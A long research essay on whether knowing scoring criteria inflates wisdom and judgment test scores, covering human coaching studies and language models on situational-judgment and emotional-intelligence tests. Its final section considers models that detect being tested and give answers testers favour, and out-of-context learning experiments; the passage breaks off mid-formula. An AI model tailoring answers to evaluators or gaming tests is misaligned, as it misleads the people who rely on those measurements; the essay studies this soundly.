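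Böhmig-Krumhaar prints excerpts from answers that scored above 5 on value relativism, and they suggest that people used the strategy in different ways. One young participant began the answer about the 14-year-old by listing educational, financial, cultural and developmental points of view, a list that would suit almost any family dilemma. Another wondered whether the suicidal friend was worried about family honour, then remarked that bringing up the family's standing could be quite wrong in Germany. This participant had used the journey to find a possible consideration and then asked whether it fitted the case. Both answers scored high, but only the second excerpt shows much judgment.

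### "Try to give a wise response"

Judith Glück and Paul Baltes tried the simpler approach of asking people to be wise, in an experiment with 318 participants in three age groups. On average, the instruction did not raise scores, according to Evidence-Based Wisdom's *Using the Concept of Wisdom to Enhance the Expression of Wisdom Knowledge*, a web summary that reprints the abstract of their 2006 paper.

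The experiment had three levels of instruction that activated the concept of wisdom to different degrees, a condition that activated the concept of intelligence, and a control condition. The abstract quotes only one instruction, "try to give a wise response". This tells participants what quality the researchers are interested in, which people in Berlin studies normally don't know. But it contains no scoring rule, so participants still have to work out what a wise answer would look like. An instruction that listed features of wisdom would come close to criteria exposure, but the abstract doesn't show whether any of the levels did this, because it describes them only as degrees of activation. The experiment is therefore not good evidence about what happens when people learn the criteria.

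Asking for a wise response also affected participants differently. People with more of the resources that go with wisdom, such as intelligence, openness and rich life experience, improved somewhat, while those with fewer did worse than they would have without the instruction.

If the reminder works by activating knowledge people already have, it should help only those with relevant knowledge. It is less clear why the others' scores fell. Perhaps they tried to sound wise and gave proverbs and general advice instead of the practical suggestions they would otherwise have made. This is speculation, but if it is true, raters are not easily fooled by people who try to sound wise without knowing what earns marks.

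The pattern also matters for validity. An instruction that changes scores does not necessarily make them less accurate. Take the earlier formula without knowledge of the criteria, S = W + e, where the score is wisdom plus random error with a variance of 0.25. Now suppose that the instruction raises the scores of people above average in wisdom and lowers those of people below average, in proportion to their distance from the average:

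S = 1.3W + e

The mean score stays the same, but the correlation between score and wisdom rises from .89 to .93 because real differences between people are now larger relative to the error. This assumes that the resources Glück and Baltes measured are a good guide to wisdom, and the figure of 1.3 is only an illustration. An instruction that helped everyone who had memorised a list of criteria, wise or not, would lower the correlation.

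### Do psychologists have an advantage?

People can learn something similar to the scoring criteria from their profession, without being given the criteria in an experiment. Clinical psychologists learn to ask for more information before they give advice and to keep their own values from dominating a conversation. Both habits match what Berlin raters look for. When Baltes and Staudinger compared clinical psychologists with people of similar age and education in other professions, the psychologists scored higher but did not come near expert level.

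The Berlin group also measured intelligence and personality, to check whether the clinical psychologists' scores reflected the type of person who enters the profession. Profession on its own still accounted for 15% of the variation in scores, more than any other single predictor. Something about the work or the training therefore seems to matter, unless the psychologists differed from the others in ways the group did not measure. It could be real experience with other people's problems, or a professional way of talking about them.

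The 21 public figures nominated as wise, whom the panel had chosen from 156 candidates, had an average age of 64. They answered two dilemmas, one on life planning and one on a friend's threatened suicide. Clinical psychologists in the same age range answered the same dilemmas, as did younger and older graduates from unrelated professions.

The nominees did at least as well as the psychologists overall, and on the suicide dilemma they scored highest of the four groups. This is impressive because clinical psychologists train for this situation, and general remarks about culture and perspective are of little use in an emergency.

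Even so, the psychologists might have scored lower without their professional habits. To find out, researchers would need to teach those habits, or the scoring criteria, to a randomly chosen half of a group of ordinary people. The cloud journey is the closest to such a test, but it covered only one criterion and didn't give people the scoring rules.

### Stepping back from one's own problems

Berlin dilemmas are about strangers, but research on wise reasoning has also looked at conflicts in people's own lives, where a different kind of instruction helps. Grossmann notes in his review that clear evidence about how situations affect wisdom is fairly recent.

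In *Boosting Wisdom*, Kross and Grossmann (2012) asked people to think about worrying events, such as their job prospects in a recession, either from their own point of view or from that of a distant observer. Those who took the observer's view showed more intellectual humility and were more aware that circumstances might change. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) found that people reason more wisely about a friend's problems than about their own, and that the difference disappears when they consider their own problems as an outsider would. In *Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021), people who kept a diary in the third person for a month reasoned more wisely about personal conflicts afterwards than they had before, and a one-week experiment gave a similar result.

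This is good evidence for activation. If people can reason wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner, they evidently have the ability but fail to use it when the partner is their own. Writing "she" instead of "I" reveals very little about scoring. It may encourage people to consider a broader perspective, which is one of the features raters code, but it doesn't suggest what to write about the other person or the future.

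An imagined dialogue helps with the answer that follows it, whereas a month of writing in a diary may change how a person habitually thinks. If so, "learning" would be a more natural word for the effect than "activation".

### Activation or criterion-targeting?

The case for activation is strongest for imagined dialogue and self-distancing, because those instructions contained little that participants could copy into an answer. More general support comes from studies, cited by Böhmig-Krumhaar, in which people largely agree on whether something is wise but cannot readily produce anything similar themselves. A suitable prompt may help them think of answers they would already recognise as good.

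This explanation can be made to fit any result, because one can say that the instruction activated hidden knowledge if scores go up, and that the knowledge is still there but the instruction was unsuitable if they don't. Böhmig-Krumhaar herself discusses this danger in a review of research on the difference between what people can do and what they show in a test. She also describes the opposite error, in which a test procedure makes people appear to have an ability they lack. An hour of practice in mentioning other cultures might have this effect.

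Criterion-targeting in the ordinary sense of trying to please raters probably doesn't explain any of the gains, because participants had no scoring rules to aim at. But an instruction can lead people to produce the features that earn credit without anyone intending it. For the cloud journey, this seems to me at least as likely as a real improvement in judgment. The differences appeared where comparing cultures earns credit, there was no clear effect on advice or on handling uncertainty, and value relativism did not rise on the dilemmas that people had seen before. Researchers did not give people all five criteria in either the dialogue experiment or the cloud experiment, so these experiments don't show how much a fully informed person would gain.

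### A test-taker with no life history

Berlin researchers use "activation" to mean that people get better access to what they have learned from living. The cloud journey suggests that second-hand knowledge, perhaps even stereotypes, also helps raise human scores. Most participants from Berlin had probably learned about everyday life in China from books, television and other people. When they worried that they knew too little, the interviewer told them that their own ideas mattered, not whether these were correct. The experiments therefore seem relevant to language models, which have not lived but have absorbed a great deal of second-hand knowledge and many stereotypes.

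Imagined dialogue is a more doubtful case. The people in the experiment chose advisers they valued, and they had often had years to find out whose advice turned out well. A model can easily write down what a grandmother, a priest and a best friend might say, but it would have to choose its advisers from descriptions of people, without having followed anyone's advice and lived with the result. Its answer might contain as many viewpoints as a person's and get the same credit for them without being based on that kind of experience.

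Self-distancing probably does little for a model that answers questions about other people's dilemmas, because the model has no marriage or career of its own at stake to step back from. For the same reason, a model that reasons calmly about someone else's divorce has not overcome the personal involvement that makes people reason badly about their own.

It is also unclear how asking a model to be wise would affect its score. Glück and Baltes found that the effect of asking people to be wise depended on their resources. A model has some of these resources, such as a great deal of knowledge, but lacks others, such as life experience, and the human results do not show which of them made the difference.

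The experiments matter for comparing models with people. Many current models work through a problem at length before they answer, and users often tell them to consider several perspectives. People in the standard Berlin session start talking as soon as they have read the card. If a model beats them by one standard deviation, its lead is no larger than the lead that people who first spent ten minutes imagining a trusted adviser's response had over people who answered immediately. A fairer comparison would also give the human participants ten minutes to think this way.

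## What happens in other tests when people know what is scored

The imagined dialogue and the cloud journey steered people towards the scoring criteria without disclosing them. Personnel psychologists have told job candidates outright what their assessors were looking for. They can also check the scores against a measure outside the test, usually a supervisor's opinion of how well the person works. Wisdom researchers rarely have a comparable measure.

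Much of this research comes from Martin Kleinmann, a psychologist at the University of Zurich, and his colleagues. They study job interviews and *assessment centres*, which are day-long events where candidates do exercises such as group discussions and presentations. Trained assessors rate the candidates on several dimensions, for example leadership or planning. Many organisers don't tell candidates what the dimensions are.

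### Working out what the assessors want

*A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work* (Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues, 2011) reviews research on the *ability to identify criteria*, which is how accurately a candidate perceives what the assessors are rating. To measure it, researchers ask candidates after each exercise to write down which dimensions they think the assessors rated and to give examples of relevant behaviour. Raters compare these guesses with the real dimensions on a scale from 0 (no fit) to 3 (complete fit) and average the results. Someone who writes only "creativity" after an exercise on assertiveness gets a 0.

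*Are rating dimensions in assessment centers transparent for participants?* (Kleinmann, 1993) found that participants who more accurately identified the dimensions they were rated on also performed better. In later studies of assessment centres, interviews and personality questionnaires, the ability to identify the criteria correlated with performance at .23 to .49. Intelligence doesn't fully explain this, since it correlates with that ability at only .20 to .30. Candidates also got better ratings on the dimensions they had identified than on those they had missed. Knowing the criteria may have improved their performance, but skill could also have helped them identify the criteria, because a good leader may notice more easily that an exercise calls for leadership.

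In one study that Kleinmann and colleagues describe, people's ability to identify the criteria correlated at .27 with supervisors' ratings of their job performance. Assessment centre scores correlated at only .21 with those ratings, and that correlation was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the ability to identify criteria. These correlations are modest (.27 corresponds to about 7% of the variation), but they suggest that assessment centres predict job performance partly because they reward people for figuring out what others want from them, which managers also have to do at work without being told the criteria.

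These results fit the earlier caveat to the score formula, that wise test-takers may pick up the criteria more easily. A participant who has only the card about Joyce and realises that her son's wishes matter has noticed something important about the problem. A model can give the same answer without having to notice this, if it learned from the manual to consider other people's values. The answer is therefore better evidence of judgment when it comes from the participant.

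### Telling candidates the dimensions

*Transparency in Structured Interviews* (Klehe, König and colleagues, 2008) reports two studies run as interview training for German graduates who were looking for work. Participants applied for an invented trainee post at a car dealer. In the first study, with 123 people, the informed group got a handout that briefly defined each scored dimension. In the second, with 269 people, interviewers also announced the dimension before every question, saying, for example, that the next question was about leadership. The uninformed group in that study later tried to match the questions to a list of eight possible dimensions and was right 37% to 54% of the time, depending on the dimension.

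Informed candidates scored higher on every dimension in both studies. The gains, calculated from the published test statistics, were 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations in the first study and 0.5 to 0.7 in the second.

Klehe and colleagues also looked at how well the interview separated the dimensions. Ideally, a candidate's answers to different questions about planning should agree, and planning scores should differ from leadership scores. In the second study, a statistical model with three separate dimensions fitted the scores better than a model with one general dimension in the informed group, but not in the uninformed group. The correlations in the first study are weaker evidence of separation. Average agreement between different measures of the same dimension rose from .20 to .39, but the correlation between different dimensions within one type of question also rose, from .30 to .46.

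In the second study, interview ratings predicted performance on other tasks about equally well in both groups. Before the interviews, everyone had taken part in two group discussions and an exercise in organising and scheduling events. Interview ratings correlated with performance on these tasks at .24 in the uninformed group and .22 in the informed group. However, the tasks were a stand-in for a job and measured the same three dimensions as the interview.

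*Transparency of Assessment Centers*, by Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues, used real supervisors' ratings of job performance and got a different result. Its 194 employed participants went through a simulated assessment centre with four exercises. The informed group saw a list of the five dimensions at the start and a sheet with examples of good behaviour before each exercise. This had no effect on average scores, but the scores correlated with job performance at .24 in the uninformed group and only .08 in the informed group.

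The difference between .24 and .08 is less certain than it looks. Ingold and colleagues tested it by comparing the two groups' correlations for each of the five dimensions (p = .045), but this treats overlapping scores from the same people as independent. Comparing .24 with .08 directly gives a p-value of about .28, assuming the 176 people whose supervisors rated them were split equally between the groups. Also, in this study and the interview studies, people joined a group according to when they were available, not at random.

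Two earlier experiments found larger differences in the same direction. According to Kleinmann and colleagues, scores in one assessment centre correlated at .62 with scores in a second one when candidates did not know the dimensions, and at .34 when they did. In a flight simulation, ratings of how directive people were correlated at .43 with their own reports from the cockpit a year later, but at −.02 if they had known that directiveness was being rated. Disclosure therefore probably makes assessment centres less predictive, but there is no good evidence that it does the same to interviews.

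Self-promotion may help to explain the loss. In the study by Ingold and colleagues, informed and uninformed candidates reported equal amounts of it. Uninformed candidates who promoted themselves more were somewhat better at their jobs (a correlation of .24), while informed candidates who did so were if anything worse (−.20). This difference between the groups was clearly significant. People who know the dimensions can advertise exactly those skills, which is close to criterion-targeting, and their self-promotion then no longer reflects how they normally behave.

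It is less clear why disclosure raised scores in the interviews but usually not in assessment centres. Kleinmann and colleagues suggest that some experiments disclosed too little or had too few participants. The amount of disclosure doesn't seem to explain much, because the handout in the first interview study worked about as well as the announcements in the second. Klehe and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that candidates only have to say what they would do in an interview, but have to actually do it in an assessment centre. A Berlin dilemma is like an interview in this respect.

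### Coaching for situational judgment tests

A *situational judgment test* describes a situation, often from work, and asks the test-taker to choose from a list of possible responses. Buyse (2011) explains in *The use of Situational Judgment Tests in Admission to Higher Education* that experts usually decide which response is best, so there is an answer key that others can teach to test-takers.

Coaching on situational judgment tests has had mixed results. *The effects of coaching on situational judgment tests in high-stakes selection* (Lievens, Buyse and colleagues, 2012) estimated a gain of about 0.5 standard deviations in a real selection procedure. Applicants chose whether to be coached, so the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups. In an earlier experiment, students learned what a good answer looks like and that they should avoid extreme ratings. Coached students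 scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the control group on one test and 0.22 lower on another.

The second of these results comes from a summary in *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity* by Stemig, Sackett and Lievens (2015). They surveyed 1,085 first-time applicants to Belgian medical schools. The test had 30 questions about dealing with patients.

| Preparation | Difference from applicants without it, in standard deviations |
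|---|---|
| Free information sessions at universities | 0.51 |
| Practice questions in the official brochure | 0.39 |
| Paid online coaching | 0.16 |
| Private tutor | −0.19 |

The two kinds of preparation that worked best were free, came from official sources and included sample questions. Adjusting for school record and parents' education reduced the two largest differences only slightly. But applicants who attended the information sessions did not get significantly better grades in later courses on communication with patients. Stemig and colleagues conclude that coaching mostly raises scores rather than skill. They may be right, but they had grades for only 154 students, and the estimate for information sessions was positive and narrowly missed significance.

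The test predicted those grades weakly, with a coefficient of .169 that fell only to .153 when the researchers controlled for coaching. They therefore think coaching poses little danger to the test's validity.

Coaching can even make interview scores better predictors. Maurer, Solamon and Lippstreu (2008) studied coaching on the content of an interview for public safety workers in *How does coaching interviewees affect the validity of a structured interview?* A blog summary, *Does interview coaching increase validity?* (2008), reports that interview scores had higher predictive validity among 146 coached workers than in an uncoached sample. Coaching may raise validity by preventing some able people from doing badly because they misunderstand what an interviewer wants.

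Having seen the test items before is a separate advantage from knowing how they are scored. *Does practice make perfect* describes Australian medical applicants who repeated a series of short interview tasks after being rejected the year before. They improved slightly on tasks that were the same or similar, but not on tasks with new content. Coaching did not help with these interviews.

### Faking on questionnaires

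Someone who knows the desired answer on a self-report questionnaire can just tick it. *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking* describes an experiment with two questionnaires that employers use to screen for dishonesty. An overt test asks directly about things like theft, while a covert one infers honesty from less obvious questions. Some participants took the tests without special instructions, some were told to "fake good", and others learned simple rules for answering one or both tests and how to avoid being caught by scales that detect faking. There was strong evidence that coaching worked on the overt test.

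Job applicants also seem to do this without instructions. Researchers often find a pattern in their answers to personality questionnaires that runs across unrelated traits, as if applicants were describing an ideal employee. Yet Kleinmann and colleagues note that these questionnaires still predict job performance about as well as they otherwise would. They cite a study in which the ability to identify criteria explained why people who fitted the ideal-employee pattern also did well in interviews and assessment centres. Someone who knows what an ideal employee would say may be more likely to behave like one.

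The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale is the easiest wisdom test to fake, because people rate their own thinking. A model can report that it considered other perspectives even if it did not. In the Berlin paradigm, the model has to come up with those perspectives itself, so knowing the criteria helps less, though still more than in a task where the test-taker has to act.

### Higher scores and worse prediction

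Mean scores and predictive validity moved independently in these studies:

| Study | What people learned | Mean score | Prediction of an outside outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klehe and colleagues, second study | The dimension behind each interview question | Higher by 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations | Unchanged (.24 and .22) |
| Ingold and colleagues | The dimensions, with examples of good behaviour | Unchanged | Lower (.24 and .08), but uncertain |
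| Stemig and colleagues | Sample questions from official sources | Higher by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations | Almost unchanged (.169 and .153) |

If disclosure raises everyone's score equally, the candidates stay in the same order and the scores predict just as well. But suppose it raises half of the candidates' scores by a point and lowers the rest by a point, perhaps because knowing the dimensions makes those candidates nervous. The mean stays the same, but the order changes and the scores become less predictive.

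A test can also predict almost as well as before when many scores rise without any improvement in skill. In the Belgian survey, 41% of applicants attended an information session. If each of them gained half a standard deviation in this way, and if attendance had nothing to do with skill, the test's correlation with later grades would fall only from .169 to about .164. Almost nobody would notice, even though two in five scores would be too high. The correlation describes the whole group, so it is little help in judging any one member's score. If a language model took a wisdom test along with a thousand people, its score could be badly inflated without any visible effect on the test's validity.

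### The closest match to a model that has read the manual

The informed candidates in the second study by Klehe and colleagues are probably the best comparison. They knew the criteria and had to produce their own answers, but didn't have to act on those answers. The coached medical applicants are a weaker match because they only had to choose answers from a list.

But the interview candidates never saw the scoring guide. On a question about how they had revised for exams, an answer scored 5 if it described making a schedule, setting priorities and organising a study group, and 1 if it described having no schedule. The Berlin manual contains both rules like these and sample answers, so a model that learned from it could gain more than the interview candidates did. Some interview coaching does include the exact scoring guidelines, along with role-play and individual feedback, which makes it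 a better analogy for a model that has read the manual and then gone through post-training.

Klehe and colleagues warn that telling only some candidates what is scored may badly distort rankings. With a gain of 0.6 standard deviations, an informed candidate would outscore an equally able uninformed one about two times out of three. The same problem arises when comparing models with people.

Personnel psychologists could check whether disclosure had spoiled their tests because they could ask supervisors how well people did their jobs. For a model, researchers would need to find out how things went for people who took its advice. Without that information, they could measure how much a scoring manual raises a model's score, but not whether the higher score is any less accurate.

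## How models score when the answer key is public and when it is not

Nobody appears to have published a study in which language models answered the Berlin dilemmas and trained raters scored the answers on the five criteria. The blog treehole.hk describes an informal trial of ChatGPT on a version of the dilemma about the 15-year-old. There seems to be only one small trial of models on the wise-reasoning tests. Most evidence on how models do on tests of this general kind comes from multiple-choice tests of social judgment and emotional intelligence.

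### "Dear Abby" letters for GPT-4 and Claude

Grossmann ran the trial because a journalist asked for it. *Dear AI*, a 2024 BBC article by Robson, describes how Grossmann wrote prompts based on "Dear Abby" letters and gave them to GPT-4 and Claude Opus, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Three research assistants scored the answers.

In one letter, a newly married woman keeps arguing with her husband because he wants them to go to bed at the same time. GPT-4 recommended an honest conversation, a compromise over bedtime, and counselling if that didn't help. The assistants gave this answer 2 out of 3 points each for recognising that things might change, looking for a compromise, and predicting how the conflict might be resolved. They gave it 0 for both intellectual humility and considering different perspectives. According to Robson, this pattern was fairly typical of both models.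 Grossmann had the impression that the models did better than people on a range of features, except for humility.

Grossmann called the analysis "quick and dirty", and no group of people answered the same prompts for comparison. Robson doesn't mention any control for prior exposure to the letters and scoring criteria, which were public.

If anything, the zeros suggest that the models weren't targeting the criteria. Humility is probably the easiest feature to fake, because a remark like "I have only heard one side of this" might earn some credit. GPT-4 could apparently recognise humility in others' writing. *Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024) compared models such as GPT-4 with expert coders at finding intellectual humility, perspective-taking and search for compromise in 347 adults' accounts of a workplace conflict, and reported robust results. People show a similar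 gap when they agree on which answers are wise but can't easily produce one.

Ordinary readers may be more generous than trained raters. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, found that people considered ChatGPT's advice more balanced than a columnist's. *Imagining and building wise machines* proposes a more thorough version of Grossmann's trial, with new and more detailed dilemmas, but reports no such experiment.

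### A test with an unpublished key

For their 2024 study *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues deliberately chose a test whose answer key was not public. The test, a German situational judgment test for teamwork, has twelve situations with four possible actions each, and test-takers choose the best and worst action in each situation. The key is based on the ratings of 109 team development consultants, with nearly 16 years of experience on average, who judged how effective each action would be.

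Test-takers gain a point for each choice that matches the key and lose a point each time they pick the worst action as the best or the best as the worst, so scores run from −24 to +24. The situations have been published in German and in English translation, but the test's developers share the key only on request. The models' training data could therefore include the situations, but probably not the key.

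Five chatbots took the test ten times each. In a separate task, they rated how effective each action was on a scale from 1 to 10. The experts had rated the same actions on a five-point scale.

| Test-taker | Mean score | Correlation with experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 | .87 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 | .80 |
| you.com's assistant | 16.8 | .82 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 14.5 | .79 |
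| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.9 | .78 |
| 276 pilot applicants | 14.2 | not measured |

The applicants were a strong comparison group, because they took the test in a real selection procedure and earlier research had found that such applicants do better on these tests than the general population. Claude's average was 1.6 standard deviations above theirs, which would put it ahead of about 94% of them if their scores follow a normal distribution. But the test is short and its internal consistency among people is low (a Cronbach's alpha of .44 to .67), so individual human scores are rough measurements. All five chatbots are long out of date, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

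The chatbots' mistakes make it unlikely that they had memorized the answer key, though someone who had obtained it could have posted it online. In the ninth situation, none of the five chose the best action in any of its ten runs, although about 59% of the applicants did. Claude made the same four mistakes every time, and these account for 4 of the 4.6 points it lost. A model that had memorized the key would not make such mistakes, and one that had memorized it badly would probably make less regular ones. Looking up the answers doesn't explain the results either. Copilot, Gemini and you.com's assistant could search the web, but Claude, which Mittelstädt and colleagues don't describe as having that ability, did best.

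#### Secret answers and familiar norms

In one situation, you and a teammate argue heatedly about how to do a task, and each of you thinks your own solution is best. You can ask an uninvolved colleague to mediate, suggest postponing the discussion, try to make your teammate give in by refuting their arguments, or insist on your own solution. Most readers would probably rule out the last two as the best action without having seen the key. They know roughly what teamwork experts recommend, because management books, training courses and advice columns often give the same advice.

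A language model can learn these norms from the same places. The chatbots' effectiveness ratings correlated on average at .90 with each other and .81 with the experts' ratings. The models therefore seem to have applied a similar standard of good teamwork, close to the experts' but distinct from it. Similar training text is a likely reason, although Copilot and ChatGPT also ran on closely related models.

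A model therefore can't copy the answers as long as the key stays secret, but it can still learn the norms that the experts used to make the key. Learning those norms is a legitimate way to do well if the test is supposed to measure knowledge of what usually works in a team. But agreement with experts on ordinary cases is weak evidence that a model can judge unusual ones for itself.

Mittelstädt and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a high score means agreement with Western experts and that nobody knows whether the test predicts a model's behaviour elsewhere as it does a person's. Gemini and you.com's assistant also had an unreliable grasp of the norms, occasionally choosing the same action as the best in one run and the worst in another.

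### Emotional-intelligence tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, used tests that were more exposed than those in the previous year's study. They gave five multiple-choice tests on understanding emotions and knowing how to deal with them to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies.

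| Test | Link to full item list in the article | Basis of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing others' emotions (STEM) | Yes | Expert judgment | 78% | 52% |
| Understanding emotions (STEU) | Yes | A theory of what causes each emotion | 78% | 60% |
| Recognising mixed emotions (GEMOK-Blends) | Yes | Typical signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work (GECo) | No | Helpful and unhelpful coping strategies | 86% | 56% |
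| Managing others' emotions at work (GECo) | No | A theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

The models averaged 80% on the three tests with public item lists and 81% on the two without. Their lead over people was 21 percentage points on the tests with public lists and 30 points on the others. If the models had relied on memory of the items, we would expect them to do best on the tests with public lists, so these results count against item recall as the main explanation. However, five tests are not many, and items from the two without public lists may have reached the training text in some other way.

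The larger lead on the GECo tests may have another cause. These tests ask what you would think or do yourself. In one item, your boss complains that you neglected your other projects while you finished an important one. Someone might truthfully tick "your boss is always unfair" and lose points. A model has no boss to be angry with, so it can easily choose the healthy thoughts. People averaged only 56% on this test, where random ticking would average 50%. Adults surely know more than that about coping with annoyance, so the test probably compared people's honest answers about themselves with models' knowledge of the recommended answers.

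The models' score on the conflict-management test is more impressive. The options represent five strategies (accommodation, collaboration, compromise, competing and avoidance), and each is correct in exactly four of the twenty items. A model that always chose collaboration would score 20%, so the models must have adapted their answers to the situation to reach 75%. They could have done this by using good judgment or by applying the published theory behind the key.

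Schlegel and colleagues don't discuss whether the models had encountered the tests or their answer keys in training. They attribute the good results to the very large datasets that models learn from, and warn that these datasets may contain false information and are largely Western. We therefore can't tell from their results how much the models relied on good judgment and how much on knowledge of the theories.

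#### Test versions written by ChatGPT

In the second half of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests. The researchers first told it the correct answers to the items it had got wrong. It then wrote 105 new scenarios with response options and decided which answers were correct. The researchers had 434 people rate how similar the new scenarios were to the old ones, to check that they were not just paraphrases. About 12% were rated rather similar to at least one original.

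Another 467 people each took both versions of one test. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions, which Schlegel and colleagues describe as statistically equivalent difficulty. But these averages combine large differences in opposite directions. Scores rose from 69% on the original STEM to 93% on the new one, and fell from 68% to 47% on the test of mixed emotions. Scores on the two versions correlated at .46 on average. The new versions also correlated slightly less with other emotional-intelligence tests (.24, compared with .32), though this difference may be due to chance.

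Only people took the new versions, so the experiment can't show whether models do worse on unfamiliar items. It is indirect evidence against pure memorisation, because a model that had only memorised the old items could hardly have written so many new ones with answers that people often agreed with. But ChatGPT-4 had just seen a full set of correct answers, so the experiment only shows what a model can do after seeing the key. The low scores on mixed emotions are also hard to interpret, because the items may have been difficult or ChatGPT-4 may have marked the wrong answers as correct.

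### Results from 2026

Some newer studies avoid keys based on expert opinion. In *PerSo* (2026), models and people read real attempts at persuasion and choose the response that succeeded. The key depends on what happened, which a model can't work out just by knowing what experts recommend. As controls, *PerSo* also tests simple programs that use only surface cues and checks whether Gemini 2.5 Pro has an advantage from having generated some of the questions.

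*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games that have no answer key. In one, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer is a program that adapts to what the player seems to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. In rock-paper-scissors, against opponents that reasoned at different depths, it adapted its reasoning to theirs and did better than people.

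The researchers also asked three older models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. This raised GPT-4.1's average payoff per round from 18.5 to 27.8, DeepSeek's from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4. Like the imagined dialogue in the Berlin experiment, the instruction added no information about the opponent. Sohail and colleagues attribute the gains to better reasoning about the opponent, but that can't explain all of them, because only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. The models may simply have varied their moves more, which was correlated with higher earnings across the groups.

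Models also do well on questionnaires about virtues. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) gave a questionnaire to nine model families, and practical wisdom had the highest average of the five virtues, at 90.4 out of 100. Courage averaged 78.0 and temperance 76.9. Wise models should score high, but so should models that can only recognise which option sounds wise. An average so near the maximum also leaves little room to distinguish good models from better ones.

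Grossmann's team found GPT-4's advice lacking in humility, but models score high on humility when they describe themselves. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026), models and human experts assessed cases and completed a scale of intellectual humility. The models averaged 41.4 and the experts 29.0. But the models' higher scores did not come with more coherent judgments, and experts who scored higher were no more consistent than other experts. The two studies tested different models, so the contrast may partly reflect two years of development. It is also consistent with humility being easier to claim on a questionnaire than to use in giving advice.

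### Are the scores measurement artifacts?

A more basic problem with questionnaire results like these is that differences between models may come from a *response bias*, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item is about, rather than from the trait in question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested this by giving 56 models personality and risk-preference measures that large groups of people had already completed.

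Their method depends on items that point in opposite directions. Someone anxious should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". If F is the average response to items of the first kind, R the average for the second kind and m the midpoint of the scale, then:

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

If a model answers 4 to every item on a scale from 1 to 5, F and R are both 4, so the trait estimate is 3, which is neutral, and the bias is 1. If the questionnaire had contained only items like "I worry about things", the same answers would have made the model look anxious and perfectly consistent.

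Among people, the two averages for anxiety-related items correlated at −.82, as they should. Among models they correlated at +.68, so models that agreed more with one kind of item also tended to agree more with its opposite. Bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the differences, where r is this correlation, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five personality traits, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

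This casts doubt on some favourable results. *AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the answers of four older models generally met the usual criteria for validity. The questionnaire had 13 statements about online shopping, all worded positively, so a model that tended to agree with everything would have seemed consistent. The models also saw their previous answers and could have matched new ones to them.

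Among wisdom tests, the finding matters most for those where models rate themselves, such as the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale or the humility scale. It doesn't explain the high scores on the teamwork and emotional-intelligence tests, because those tests have correct answers and a model that preferred, say, the first option regardless of content would usually lose points. Meyer and colleagues also studied differences between models rather than how well models do on average. Most of their models were fairly small, and the ten proprietary ones had about half as much bias as the open-weight ones, though still more than the average person.

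A model that gave the same all-purpose, tentative answer to every dilemma in the Berlin paradigm would show something like a response bias, even though it would not be answering on a rating scale. The equivalent of "I keep my cool" would be a dilemma that calls for a quick and definite answer. Suppose that raters scored only how tentative the answers were, from 1 to 7, and gave a model 6 both on dilemmas of this kind and on those that call for a tentative answer. By the formula above, its bias would be 2 and its trait estimate would be 4, the midpoint, so the scores would give no evidence that it could tell when to be tentative.

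## Experiments on whether models act on criteria they have read or been trained on

A language model could answer every dilemma in the same tentative, balanced way for at least three reasons. It may have read the scoring criteria in training and be applying them. It may detect that it is being tested and give the kind of answer testers tend to like. Or its developers may have rewarded such answers in post-training.

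A model may not follow a rule it has read, just as people who know the rules of good listening may still interrupt. Researchers have studied each explanation, but with rules other than the Berlin criteria.

### Rules that a model has only read about

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model can carry out a behavior after training only on a description of it. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on descriptions of seven made-up chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that replies in German, without including any sample replies. They then asked the model in English how Pangolin would answer a simple question. Training on 300 identical copies of each description raised the share of correct answers from 2% to at most 6%, while training on 300 different wordings raised it to 17%. Larger models scored higher, but all of them were better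 at stating what a chatbot does than at doing it.

The five Berlin criteria appear in print in many different wordings, and this kind of variety worked for GPT-3. The detailed scoring rules come mainly from one manual. The 17% figure does not indicate how current models would perform, because they are far more capable and can reason before they answer, whereas GPT-3 had to answer immediately.

In another experiment, the same team combined reading with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn more reward. The task was to write a film review, and the reward was:

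R = sentiment + 10 × German

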